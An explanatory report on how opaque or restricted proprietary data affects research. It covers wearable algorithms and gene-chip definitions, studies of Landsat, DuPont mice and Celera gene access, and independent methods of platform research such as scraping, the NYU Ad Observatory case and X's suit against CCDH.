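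Many makers combine several estimates into one "readiness" or "recovery" score, with weights they largely keep secret, as *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* points out. Some researchers use such scores as study outcomes. *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology* is the plan for a trial in Mexico City whose main outcome is Samsung's sleep score, a number from 1 to 100. The team chose this score partly because wearers see it and try to improve it. They acknowledge that Samsung's secrecy limits how exactly anyone can reproduce the score, and that they cannot compare it directly with another maker's.

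### Two exports from one Apple Watch

Jukka-Pekka Onnela, a biostatistician at Harvard, usually avoids consumer devices in his research. In 2021 he was considering the Apple Watch for a study with neurosurgeons at a Boston hospital and wanted to check how reliable its data were. His collaborator Hassan Dawood had exported his own heart rate variability readings twice, on 5 September 2020 and 15 April 2021. The two files overlapped for 640 days, beginning in December 2018, and the readings for those days should have been identical.

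Onnela showed that two exports of the same wearable data did not match in *Exporting the same data from a wearable twice*, a post on the website of his open-source research platform, Beiwe. Average daily heart rate variability was similar, at 52 milliseconds in the first export and 55 in the second. But the variance fell from 1,240 to 572, so a day's typical distance from the average fell from about 35 milliseconds to 24. The two exports had a correlation of 0.67, so either one accounted for less than half of the day-to-day variation in the other.

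Onnela attributed the difference to Apple changing its algorithm between the two dates, and called such algorithms "black boxes". Apple later told The Verge that it does not apply new algorithms to past data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch 'black box' algorithms unreliable for medical research*. The company could not explain the difference but suggested that third-party export apps might cause problems, and Dawood had used one.

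Apple's suggestion is plausible. An average of a few readings varies more from day to day than an average of many, so an app that skipped some readings in the first export could have produced a similar mean with a much larger variance. Can I Blog Too's *Changes in Apple Health Export* (2021), a blog post, also gives Apple some support. It compared two exports made about a year apart and reported that data outside workouts had not changed. However, the comparison matched records by time and type, and may not have checked the values.

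The blogger did find that Apple had begun to summarise workouts more than 90 days old. The export for a 65-minute walk contained 658 heart rate readings if the walk was recent, but only 7 if it was older. The full readings were still on the phone. Apple did not summarise HRV this way, so the change cannot explain Onnela's result, but it shows that two exports can differ even when the stored data are the same.

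Onnela's case involved one wearer, and 9to5Mac's *Researchers say Apple Watch data could be unreliable for health studies* describes it as informal, so it is weak evidence that Apple recalculates old data. It better shows how little a researcher can find out, because neither Onnela nor Apple could say why the files differed. His team went back to medical-grade devices.

The blogger's resting heart rate is a clearer example of a changed definition. It jumped in December 2020, when the blogger installed the watch's new software, watchOS 7. Earlier versions could not tell whether a wearer was asleep, so the reported figure was close to the lowest rate of the night. Version 7 introduced sleep tracking and apparently excluded sleeping hours from the figure. Apple's release notes did not mention the change, although a note in its Health app explained that the figure leaves out sleep. This is also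 one person's data, but the jump coincided with the update, after which the watch's records ended before the blogger's usual bedtime. A team using the watch to test a relaxation course that winter could have wrongly concluded that the course raised people's heart rates.

### Updates in the middle of a study

*The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, a later study of a larger group of Apple Watch wearers, found that a large majority installed every major software version released during the study. Apple releases one each year, so a study that lasts several years will probably include several versions. The team estimated that the resulting bias could be large and could make a real effect look bigger or smaller.

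WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, changed its method for measuring sleep on 24 February 2025. The company told users in *Are you going to update my past data* that it would not recalculate older nights, and that any shift in their trends would reflect better accuracy rather than a change in how they slept. In mid-April it also added measures of consistency, efficiency and stress to its Sleep Performance score, according to *Linking Attainment of Wearable-Derived Sleep and Physical Activity Recommendations with Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*. Anyone who followed WHOOP users through that spring therefore has two breaks in their data within about two months.

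WHOOP at least announced the February change, but it did not recalculate older data, so a long series that spans the change mixes two methods. Recalculating everything would have made the series consistent, but nobody could then have retrieved the numbers behind earlier papers. A maker could avoid both problems by offering the old and new versions side by side.

Updates also limit how long a validation study stays useful. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients* (2026) tested a Fitbit on heart patients between October 2022 and March 2023. The team say that their results apply only to the firmware (the device's built-in software) in use then, and that makers frequently update algorithms without telling users.

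Apple says in *Grounded in Science* that it validates features in studies before releasing them, but the validation may not cover what a researcher needs. The company's paper on the Series 12 watch, released in September 2026, covers workouts and waking activities but not nights, according to the5krunner's *Apple Watch 12 heart rate white paper* (2026). The watch's new Readiness feature depends mainly on overnight data.

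The Series 12 measures HRV up to 24 times more often than its predecessor, according to *Apple Watch Series 12 and iOS 27* (Michalak, 2026). The article appears on the website of a company with a commercial interest in wearable data. If the claim is correct, a participant who upgrades during a study will probably have steadier daily averages for that reason alone. Apple also made RMSSD available to outside apps, which had previously received only the standard deviation. This should make its watches easier to compare with other devices, but Apple does not share the Readiness score with those apps.

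### The activity count

ActiGraph makes small movement monitors for research. By the end of 2021, scientists had published more than 20,000 papers using them, according to *Quantification of acceleration as activity counts in ActiGraph wearable* (Neishabouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). The monitors measure acceleration many times a second, but the early models could not store all the measurements, so they added up the movement in each "epoch", typically 10 to 60 seconds, and kept only the total, which ActiGraph called the activity count. Since 2010, researchers have been able to get raw recordings lasting several days from the company, but they have continued to use counts.

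Health studies convert counts into categories of exercise. In a study of cancer patients, *Psychometric properties of two physical activity questionnaires, the AQuAA and the PASE*, the researchers treated fewer than 100 counts a minute as sedentary, 100 to 1,951 as light activity, 1,952 to 5,724 as moderate and anything higher as vigorous. Whether a patient exercised enough therefore depends on how the device counts. ActiGraph's recent models do so in six steps:

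1. The software converts the recording to 30 measurements a second.
2. It filters out changes that are too slow or too fast to be typical human movement.
3. It multiplies the result by about 17.1, to match the range of the company's first model, and ignores minus signs.
4. It sets values below 4 to zero and values above 128 to 128, and rounds the rest down.
5. It averages every three values and rounds down, which leaves ten values a second.
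6. It adds up these values over the epoch.

If three successive values are 3.5, 40.2 and 150 after the third step, the fourth step changes them to 0, 40 and 128. Their average is 56, so this tenth of a second adds 56 counts.

Small choices in this procedure can matter. A minute at the lower limit of moderate activity has 1,952 counts, or just over 3 for each tenth of a second, so the result may depend heavily on how the software treats values below 4. Other makers calculate counts differently. Philips's Actical monitor adds up movement over 15 seconds and rounds the total to a whole number, as *Correlates of Person-Specific Rates of Change in Sensor-Derived Physical Activity Metrics* describes. A limit that researchers set for one brand may therefore be wrong for another.

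For years ActiGraph published the method its earliest models used to calculate activity counts, but not the methods used in later versions, so outsiders tried to reconstruct those. Brønd and colleagues fed raw recordings into their own program and adjusted it until its output resembled ActiGraph's. In everyday conditions the average difference was only 2.2%, but the two counts could differ by much more for individual participants. For the participant with the widest range, 95% of the differences lay between 156 counts too few and 140 too many in each 10 seconds. Either extreme is more than 800 counts a minute, over two-fifths of the threshold for moderate activity. The errors grew as people moved more vigorously, and the reconstruction put some activity in the wrong category.

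In 2022 Neishabouri and colleagues, most of them ActiGraph employees, published the full calculation and a free program that performs it. The program's results matched those of the company's own software on thousands of simulated recordings. Researchers could then see that the reconstruction had gone wrong by using a different filter and performing many of the steps in another order. They could also recalculate counts from any stored raw recording, or apply ActiGraph's method to recordings from another brand.

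Publication also showed researchers which movements contribute most to the counts. The filter responds most strongly to movements that repeat about 0.76 times a second. It halves the strength of those that repeat about 2.1 times a second and weakens faster ones further. Researchers studying fast movement can now judge whether counts suit their purpose.

Researchers cannot answer every question about older studies with the published program. The first model filtered the signal with an electrical circuit rather than software, and researchers have found that different generations of the device give different results, notably in how many minutes of vigorous activity they record.

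### Gene chips and their definition files

Affymetrix's GeneChips caused a different problem. The company told researchers how its chips identified genes, but the information went out of date.

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA, and a GeneChip measures how many copies are present. Each spot on the chip holds millions of identical DNA strands, called probes, which are 25 letters long and stick to RNA with the matching sequence. A probe set of 11 to 20 different probes usually represents one gene. Affymetrix supplies a chip description file that lists the probes in each set, and software uses this file to combine the signals from the spots into one figure for the gene.

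Affymetrix chose the probes using the gene databases available when it designed each chip. *Novel definition files for human GeneChips based on GeneAnnot* explains that the number in the name of one widely used human chip, HG-U133, comes from the database version, Build 133. As scientists corrected the human genome sequence, some probes turned out to match a different gene, several genes or none. In *Framework for reanalysis of publicly available Affymetrix® GeneChip® data sets*, Saka, Harrison and colleagues (2017) found that, of the 603,158 probes on a later version of that chip, 40,680 had no exact match in the current genome and 36,493 matched more than one place.

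Suppose a probe set for gene A has 11 probes, but 3 of them match gene B. Every probe gives a signal of 100 in healthy tissue. In a tumour, gene B doubles its activity and gene A does not change. If the software averages the signals, the result for gene A rises from 100 to 127, and the researchers report an increase that did not happen.

In *Evolving gene/transcript definitions significantly alter the interpretation of GeneChip data*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2005) used up-to-date databases to regroup the probes on more than a dozen popular chips. The old and new groupings produced lists of "differentially expressed" genes (those more or less active in one group of samples than in another) that differed by about 30% to 50%, whichever method of analysis they used. They warned that many published conclusions might be seriously flawed.

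Later teams found smaller differences. *Transcript-based redefinition of grouped oligonucleotide probe sets using AceView* reports that 13% to 16% of genes or probe sets appeared under only one of the two definitions. Alberts, Terpstra and colleagues (2007), in *A verification protocol for the probe sequences of Affymetrix genome arrays*, compared prostate tumours with healthy tissue. They found 943 probe sets with raised activity under both definitions, 32 under only the new one and 41 under only the old one.

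| Comparison | What the researchers did to the definitions | Results that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Regrouped all probes into new sets | 30–50% |
| *Transcript-based redefinition* | Regrouped probes by the different RNA versions of each gene | 13–16% |
| Alberts and colleagues | Kept only probes that they could verify | About 7% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the method, since regrouping every probe changes more than removing the bad ones. The teams also used different chips and data. These percentages overstate the damage to conclusions, because a gene counts as different even if it only just crosses the significance threshold, and most of the mismatched genes in the second comparison were close to it.

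Sandberg and Larsson (2007), in *Improved precision and accuracy for microarrays using updated probe set definitions*, found that the new definitions gave more precise and more accurate measurements than the old ones. Dai and colleagues were right to recommend reanalysis, even if their figure of 30% to 50% is too high for the average study.

Researchers could reanalyze the data because they had stored the signal from each probe separately from the definitions. By May 2016, a public archive held about 1.8 million samples from gene-activity experiments. But more than ten years after Dai and colleagues' warning, Saka and colleagues found that the corrected definitions had been used for only about 5% of the archived samples for the main human chip and 2.4% for the rat chip.

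### Remedies and where they fail

The gene chips are the best argument for keeping the raw signal, which lets researchers repeat an analysis when a better method appears. But makers of consumer devices may not release it. *Harnessing AI for Hypothyroidism Monitoring Using Wearable-Derived Heart Rate Data* notes that Fitbit's software processes the optical signal internally. Some newer devices are more open. *HEART-Watch* (2025) is a public dataset of signals from Google's Pixel Watch that lets researchers calculate heart rate and HRV with their own programs. Raw signals still contain errors from movement and poor skin contact, and someone has to write and test the program that handles them. They also leave out anything the sensor didn't record, so researchers can discard a bad probe on a gene chip but cannot add one for a gene that the chip missed.

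Another remedy is to calibrate the device against a trusted reference, such as a chest electrocardiogram for heart rate. The calibration may no longer hold after an update, so *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) recommends occasional reference measurements throughout a study. A team might ask some participants to wear a chest monitor for one night a month. This costs money, and the results may not apply to people unlike those tested. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* tested only apparently healthy adults, but atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of heart rhythm, interferes with readings of heart rate variability. Reference measurements have errors too, since experts do not always agree on how to score a night's sleep recorded in a laboratory.

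Researchers can also run two devices or two software versions on the same people and calculate a conversion between them. This reduced the gap between ActiGraph's first monitor and the Actical. Brain-imaging teams do something similar when they change scanners. But both versions must be available at once, and a conversion that works for the average person may be wrong for an individual. Olivia Walch, a sleep researcher at the University of Michigan, doubted anyone could put four Fitbits with different software on each participant. She thought consumer devices could still show broad trends, but that relying on a particular day's HRV was riskier.

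The simplest way to protect a study is to stop updates while it runs. *Revisiting customized algorithms for research grade devices* reports that Oura, which makes a sleep-tracking ring, lets research teams "freeze" its firmware and announces major updates months ahead. Freezing keeps a study consistent, but it also preserves any errors in the old version, and the maker decides whether to allow it. It does not help researchers who use data that people have already collected on their own watches. They can at least record the software version for each reading. The hypothyroidism study listed the firmware in use at the end of each component study, but this does not show when earlier updates happened.

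Onnela would accept consumer devices if makers released raw data or told researchers when algorithms changed. Asking makers to publish the algorithms goes further. In *Toward better evaluation of consumer sleep technologies* (2025), de Zambotti, Vallat and colleagues, most of whom work for Oura, list opaque proprietary algorithms among the barriers to using such devices in medicine. A company that wants to sell to hospitals therefore has a commercial reason to disclose more.

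Partial disclosure is more common. Apple (2024) describes the signals it uses to estimate calories, including acceleration, elevation and location, but knowing these signals is not enough to recalculate the estimates. ActiGraph published enough for anyone to recalculate its activity counts, but by then its monitors had been the most widely used in research for over two decades. Researchers can now recalculate their counts or try a better measure, but only if they kept their raw recordings.

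## What happened to research when prices and licences were lifted

The counts of Twitter studies could not show how much research the 2023 closure prevented, because they had no comparison group. Economists have come closer to measuring the effect of such restrictions by studying cases where an owner lowered its prices or loosened its licence. They compare research on the material that became easier to get with research on similar material whose terms stayed the same.

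### Landsat images

Landsat is a US satellite programme that has photographed the Earth since 1972. Scientists compare images of the same place from different years to measure changes such as deforestation. In 1985 the government transferred the programme and all its past images to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free.

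An average study needed at least six images, so its cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, according to *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020). Five teams working on the same places could buy the images together for $3,000 per team.

In 2008 the US Geological Survey put Landsat images online for free. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads then rose substantially and scientific uses expanded rapidly. Downloads are a poor measure of research, though, since free images also attract people who never publish. Nagaraj and colleagues studied publications only up to 2005, so their results show the effect of the 1995 change, when images became cheaper and easier to share but were not yet free.

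Researchers collected about 24,000 publications that mentioned Landsat. A program matched the place names in each title and abstract to the fixed blocks of land, about 115 miles on each side, that single images cover. The number of publications had stopped growing under the private operator and rose quickly after 1995. Publications in Earth and environmental science as a whole showed no such change in trend.

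By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many good images and others with few. If easier access caused the rise, research should have grown more on the well-photographed blocks, because scientists could get more images of them. Nagaraj and colleagues therefore compared how much publications increased after 1995 in blocks with above-average coverage and in the rest. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than totals, so it allows for some blocks having always interested scientists more.

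Annual publications on the well-photographed blocks rose by a factor of three relative to the poorly photographed ones, and highly cited publications rose by a factor of six. The chance that a block had any publication in a given year rose by about half. The article's main text gives no margins of error for these figures. The sixfold rise also starts from a very low base, since on average there was about one highly cited publication a year for every 500 blocks.

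The results were similar when Nagaraj and colleagues left out China, where science was growing fast. They also found that Landsat publications increased more than other Earth science publications about the same blocks. However, some scientists may have shifted their work from poorly photographed places to better photographed ones, in which case the threefold rise would overstate the gain to science as a whole. The team also could not fully separate the effect of the lower price from that of the new sharing rule, which they think may have mattered more.

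### Who used the cheaper images

Most of the growth came from scientists with fewer resources. Publications increased more at universities ranked 50 to 200 in the world than at the top 50, and more in lower-income countries than in rich ones.

Nagaraj and colleagues also compared publications by "incumbents", who had published with Landsat data before 1995, with those by newcomers. Newcomers' publications introduced 3,982 places that nobody had studied with Landsat before, compared with 1,965 for incumbents. This was partly because newcomers published more, but each of their publications was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place. Newcomers also used an average of 2.49 words per publication that had not appeared in earlier Landsat abstracts, compared with 1.73 for incumbents. Some of these words concerned a disease spread by a freshwater snail, which researchers had studied in China's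 Sichuan province.

Newcomers tended to work closer to home. Outside the United States, the average distance between the authors and a newly studied place was 3,196 km. If incumbents had studied those places instead, the average would have been 5,799 km.

These results are weaker evidence about cause than the comparison between blocks, because any field gains new people over ten years, and some of the newcomers would have started using Landsat even at the old price.

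### Mice under licence

Medical researchers use mice to study cancer and other human diseases. In the 1980s they learned to engineer mice with particular genes, and the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of the methods. One produced the OncoMouse, which carries a gene that makes it prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, switches a chosen gene on or off in one type of tissue.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) describes DuPont's terms. Two scientists who wanted to share one of these mice had to sign a licence, pay a fee and use a formal contract, even if one of them had made the mouse. They also had to report their progress to DuPont every year and give the company rights over any commercial product from their research. Jaffe's *Ongoing Battle over Transgenic Mice* reports that Klaus Rajewsky of the University of Cologne, who created a mouse of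 this kind in 1994, filled in a DuPont form every time a colleague asked for the mouse.

Some scientists ignored the rules. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit organisation that supplies research mice, announced that it would distribute OncoMice without a licence. The laboratory did not do the same for Cre-lox mice.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then negotiated two agreements with DuPont. The *Memorandum of understanding* (1998) let researchers at the NIH, and at non-profit institutions it funded, use Cre-lox without charge for non-commercial biomedical research. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) did the same for the OncoMouse. Under both, researchers still could not use the mice for a company's benefit, and companies still had to pay DuPont for a licence. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close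 off new research avenues?* (2016), academics could now get a mouse by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee to cover costs.

### Counting the follow-up studies

When scientists create a new mouse, they publish a paper about it, and others who use the mouse normally cite that paper. Murray and colleagues therefore used citations to estimate how much research each mouse supported. Their sample of 2,171 such papers included 28 on Cre-lox mice and 102 on OncoMice. The other 2,041 papers, the comparison group, covered mice with natural mutations and "knock-out" mice, in which scientists had disabled a gene. Academics could already get these mice freely.

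The comparison group matters because papers usually attract fewer citations as they age. Suppose a typical paper about a DuPont mouse received 20 citations a year before the agreements and 13 afterwards, while a similar paper about another mouse went from 20 to 10. After the agreements, the DuPont paper received 30% more citations than it would have if it had followed the comparison group.

Philippe Aghion, one of the researchers, presented their main estimates in a lecture, *Économie de la science* (2016).

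| Citations to papers about DuPont's mice | Estimated effect of the agreements |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| First three years | +22% |
| Years four to six | +43% |
| Cre-lox mice only | +47% |
| OncoMice only | +27% |
| By senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had | +14%, not significant |
| With keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
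| With old keywords | −7%, not significant |

The slides mark which results are statistically significant but give no margins of error. The margin must be wide for Cre-lox, since the estimate depends on only 28 papers. The larger effect for Cre-lox is consistent with the fact that many laboratories could already get OncoMice informally.

The researchers also checked whether citations to papers about DuPont's mice had been growing faster than citations to the other papers before the agreements, and found no sign of this. In that test, citations rose by 15% straight after the agreements, though this result was only weakly significant, and then by about another 5% each year. The total increase after three years was about a third, close to the main estimate.

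The increase in new authors and keywords suggests that DuPont's terms had mainly discouraged people from trying something new. A laboratory that already had a mouse and a licence could carry on with its work, but one that wanted to test an unusual idea had to accept DuPont's terms before knowing whether the idea was any good.

### Genes that Celera held for two years

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 to sequence human DNA. Its laboratories had to post new data online within 24 hours. In 1999 a private company, Celera, began its own sequencing, and in 2001 it published an incomplete draft and stopped. Celera controlled its data on each gene through contracts until the public project sequenced that gene, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

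*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) describes the terms of access to Celera's data. Anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise it, and academics could use it in publications. Pharmaceutical companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Customers knew that the data would soon be free but, according to Celera's founder, Craig Venter, "didn't want to wait for it".

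Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6% of those known. Williams first compared them with 2,851 genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the public project's genes. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of Celera's terms. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were probably less promising. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000. The adjustment reduced the gap in later papers from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene.

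Williams then compared each Celera gene before and after the public project released it, using other genes to account for general trends. The table gives both sets of estimates as percentages of the average for all genes, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Williams's standard errors.

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera genes and other genes, adjusted for earlier papers | Papers, 2001–2009 | 15% | 6–24% |
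| | Gene linked to a trait or disease | 35% | 28–41% |
| | Gene used in a diagnostic test | 23% | 7–40% |
| Same gene before and after release | Papers a year | 45% | 36–54% |
| | Gene linked to a trait or disease | 22% | 18–26% |

Williams summarises the reduction as 20% to 30%, which is a fair middle figure, but the estimates for papers alone range from 15% to 45%, depending on the method. Williams also uses the unadjusted gap to calculate that Celera's terms led to about 1,400 fewer papers and 40 fewer diagnostic tests. The adjusted gap implies about 550 fewer papers (range roughly 225 to 880) and 24 fewer tests.

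Newly sequenced genes may attract more papers after a year or two regardless of licensing. Williams's last comparison accounts for this by covering only Celera genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which group it was in. Both groups attracted more papers in the year of their release and similar numbers after that. But through 2009, the genes released in 2003 remained less likely than those released in 2002 to have a known link to a trait or disease.

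The data are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of a year of research. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall reduction, because the gap between the two groups was significant at the 5% level only in 2007 and 2008.

Researchers put off by Celera's terms may have studied other genes instead. If so, the terms changed what scientists worked on more than they reduced the total amount of research. The same could be true of the terms for using the mice.

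Research fell even though Celera formally let academics use the data for free. Williams suggests that academics were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to commercialise their work, which would have meant negotiating with a company that was developing similar products.

### Whether exclusive rights paid for the tools

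All these estimates concern tools that already existed. If companies develop some tools only because they expect to charge for them, forcing companies to open those tools could lead to fewer new ones, and a study of existing tools would miss that loss.

This objection is weakest for Landsat. The government launched the satellites and collected the early images before the private operator took over, so the operator's fees cannot have been the reason for collecting those images. Fees might still help pay for running a programme, and Nagaraj and colleagues accept that recovering such costs may sometimes be necessary.

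The concern about who will pay for new inventions is stronger for the mice. DuPont had funded the Harvard laboratory that developed the OncoMouse, in return for first refusal on any patentable results, and one of its own scientists invented Cre-lox. The published mouse study, *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is good evidence that scientists kept making mice with the existing methods, but it does not show whether a company would still pay to invent the next method. In a footnote to a 2009 draft, Murray and colleagues say they do not address how to finance the original discovery.

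DuPont also kept the right to charge companies, which limited its loss. Free use for academics and paid licences for companies may be a reasonable compromise, but research still suffered under Celera's terms, which were similar on paper. After 1998, academics using Cre-lox mice had two advantages that Celera's users lacked. The NIH had negotiated standard written terms for the institutions it funded, and the Jackson Laboratory could supply the mice under a separate agreement that Russo described in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*.

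Celera is the strongest example in favour of exclusive rights. The public Human Genome Project originally planned to finish in 2005. After Celera's founders announced in May 1998 that they would sequence the genome within three years, the project moved its deadline to 2003 and added an early draft. Many observers attributed the change to the competition.

If Celera held 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, a rough estimate of the total delay is 2,300 gene-years, or about one month for each of the 27,882 known genes. If every gene is equally valuable, Celera's entry would have made up for its restrictions by getting the whole genome sequenced a month earlier. Scientists had sequenced many genes before Celera started, so it would have had to speed up the rest by more than a month, but probably still by months rather than years.

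Williams does not estimate this benefit and says the study cannot judge whether Celera's entry was good overall. The study takes Celera's entry as given and measures the harm done by the restrictions. Williams suggests that a government could have kept the benefit and avoided most of the harm by paying Celera a lump sum to release its gene data immediately. They would have had to agree on a price, and Celera would probably have asked for a lot, since individual drug companies were paying up to $15 million a year for data that would be free by 2003.

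## Research without the company's permission

Scientists who wanted to use Landsat or the mice could only wait for price cuts and looser licences. People who study websites can sometimes collect the data themselves. McGrady, Zuckerman and Zheng (2025), in *AI Companies Threaten Independent Social Media Research*, call this "un-permissioned" research. It frees a team from the company's quotas and project reviews, but the company can block the team's computers or sue.

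### Copying public pages

Scraping means using a program to copy information from web pages into a structured file. The program opens a page much as a browser does, saves the parts the researcher wants, such as the text, date and author, and moves on to the next page. McGrady and colleagues, who study YouTube, use a free tool called yt-dlp, which takes a list of video IDs and downloads the videos or the information attached to them.

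Scraping lets researchers answer some questions that they cannot answer with an API. Even good APIs rarely let researchers draw a random sample, which is often the only reliable way to estimate something about a whole platform. A scraper can draw one by guessing IDs. Suppose a site has a million possible video IDs, and a program tries 10,000 at random and finds 300 videos. About 3% of the IDs are in use, so the site has about 30,000 videos, and the 300 are a random sample of them.

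McGrady and colleagues used random sampling to estimate that YouTube had about 15 billion videos, nearly three times as many as in 2020. They also found that 2.62% were in the "News & Politics" category, but the categories mean little because most people leave the default setting.

A scraper usually collects only what a site shows to any visitor. It misses private accounts and deleted posts, and it cannot show which posts a particular person saw. The data are free, but someone has to repair the program when the site changes.

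### Browser extensions and the NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can record parts of the web pages they visit. The extension can capture material that scrapers cannot reach, such as advertisements aimed at particular groups. If a campaign shows an advertisement only to retired people in Ohio, a retired volunteer there might see it even if a researcher in New York never does. The method misses everyone who does not volunteer and whatever the volunteers see in a phone app. Researchers must also recruit volunteers, protect their privacy and maintain the extension.

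The best-known example is Ad Observer, a browser extension from New York University (NYU) that copied the political advertisements volunteers saw on Facebook into a public database, the Ad Observatory. On 16 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy to switch it off and delete the data by 30 November, according to NYU Local's *Facebook Demands Shutdown of NYU Research on Political Ads Targeting*. The company said the extension scraped information in violation of its terms, which protected users' privacy. Sellars (2020) replied in *Facebook’s threat to the NYU Ad Observatory* that this was not scraping.

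The researchers kept going, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts and the project's access to the platform. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that Facebook had spent months trying to offer the researchers data in a way that protected privacy, and that it had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The order was a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

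The privacy concern had some basis. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but a Facebook page can also show the names and comments of people who had not. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had started with an academic's app that collected data about its users' friends. However, the NYU researchers said they had taken precautions against collecting names, user ID numbers and lists of friends (Ingram, 2021, *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*). EFF, a digital rights group, argued that the extension threatened only Facebook's secrecy.

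The FTC rejected the legal part of Facebook's argument within days. On 5 August, Samuel Levine wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on the FTC's behalf that the settlement had not required Facebook to act, and that the company had since acknowledged this (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). A later letter from the Office of Senator Warner (2021) quotes Levine as saying that the settlement allowed exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". Facebook had also promised to consult the FTC in advance but did not.

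After the FTC's letter, the researchers' lawyers were still calling on Facebook to restore the accounts. Although Facebook could shut the researchers out of its service, it could not remove the extension from thousands of volunteers' browsers.

### Donated records and test accounts

In the EU, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and many platforms offer this as a file to download. In a data donation study, users request their files and pass them to researchers, usually after removing anything they want to keep private. The files may include private activity, such as searches and viewing history. They may also go back years, whereas a browser extension records only what happens after a volunteer installs it.

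Data donation can give biased results because donors may differ from other users. Suppose a platform has 200 heavy users, who spend three hours a day on it, and 800 light users, who spend one hour. The true average is 1.4 hours. If 5% of the heavy users and 15% of the light users donate their files, the sample has 10 heavy users and 120 light ones, and its average is about 1.15 hours. Researchers can correct for this only if they know from another source how many heavy users there are. They must also persuade each person to request their data, write software to read each platform's files, and store very personal data securely.

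Test accounts avoid the need for volunteers. The researcher creates an account for an invented person, makes it behave in a set way and records what the platform shows it. Bekavac and Mayer's invented Instagram user was one of these. Researchers can also run two accounts that differ only in their stated age. If both watch the same videos but get different recommendations, age is a likely reason. (They need several pairs, because two identical accounts may also get different recommendations by chance.)

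Test accounts show how a platform responds to a given kind of behaviour, but not how many real people behave that way. They cost much less than a panel of volunteers, but someone has to run them for weeks or months, and the platform may delete any it recognises as fake.

### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, publishes reports on harmful material on social media. In February 2023 it reported that ten accounts that Twitter had banned and then reinstated would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. Its researchers had collected 9,615 public posts from those accounts with a scraping tool that used Twitter's search function. For other work, CCDH had used Brandwatch, a company that analysed posts under a contract with Twitter. X, as Twitter was later renamed, alleged that CCDH had accessed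 Brandwatch with a login belonging to one of its customers, the European Climate Foundation.

X sued on 31 July 2023, claiming that CCDH's publications had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars because advertisers had stopped spending. On 25 March 2024, federal judge Charles Breyer (2024) dismissed all four claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*.

| Claim | What X alleged | Why it failed |
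|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | CCDH accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, and the terms banned scraping | X's losses came from advertisers' reaction to the report, not from the scraping |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law) | CCDH entered Brandwatch's system without permission | X showed no harm to computers or data |
| Interference with a contract, and inducing a breach of contract | CCDH's access made Brandwatch break its promise to X to keep the data secure | CCDH had not made Brandwatch do anything, and the losses again came from what CCDH published |

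X's lawyers conceded at the hearing that the company would not have suffered any of the losses it claimed if CCDH had scraped the posts but published nothing. This mattered because US free speech law makes it hard to win damages for harm to reputation. A company seeking them would normally have to sue for defamation, which has stricter standards of proof, and X had chosen not to.

X then asked to add to its claim the cost of investigating the scraping, which it estimated at dozens of staff hours or more. Breyer refused because CCDH's report had explained what it collected and how. He concluded that X had brought the case "in order to punish CCDH" for criticising it.

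The ruling protects researchers less than this language suggests. Breyer did not decide whether X's ban on scraping was valid, or even whether it covered CCDH's conduct. He also relied on the small scale of the collection and accepted that large-scale scraping can overload a website. A university team that copied millions of posts would be in a weaker position. Anyone who accepted X's terms after the lawsuit might be too, since Breyer reasoned in part that in 2019 CCDH could not have foreseen X's losses.

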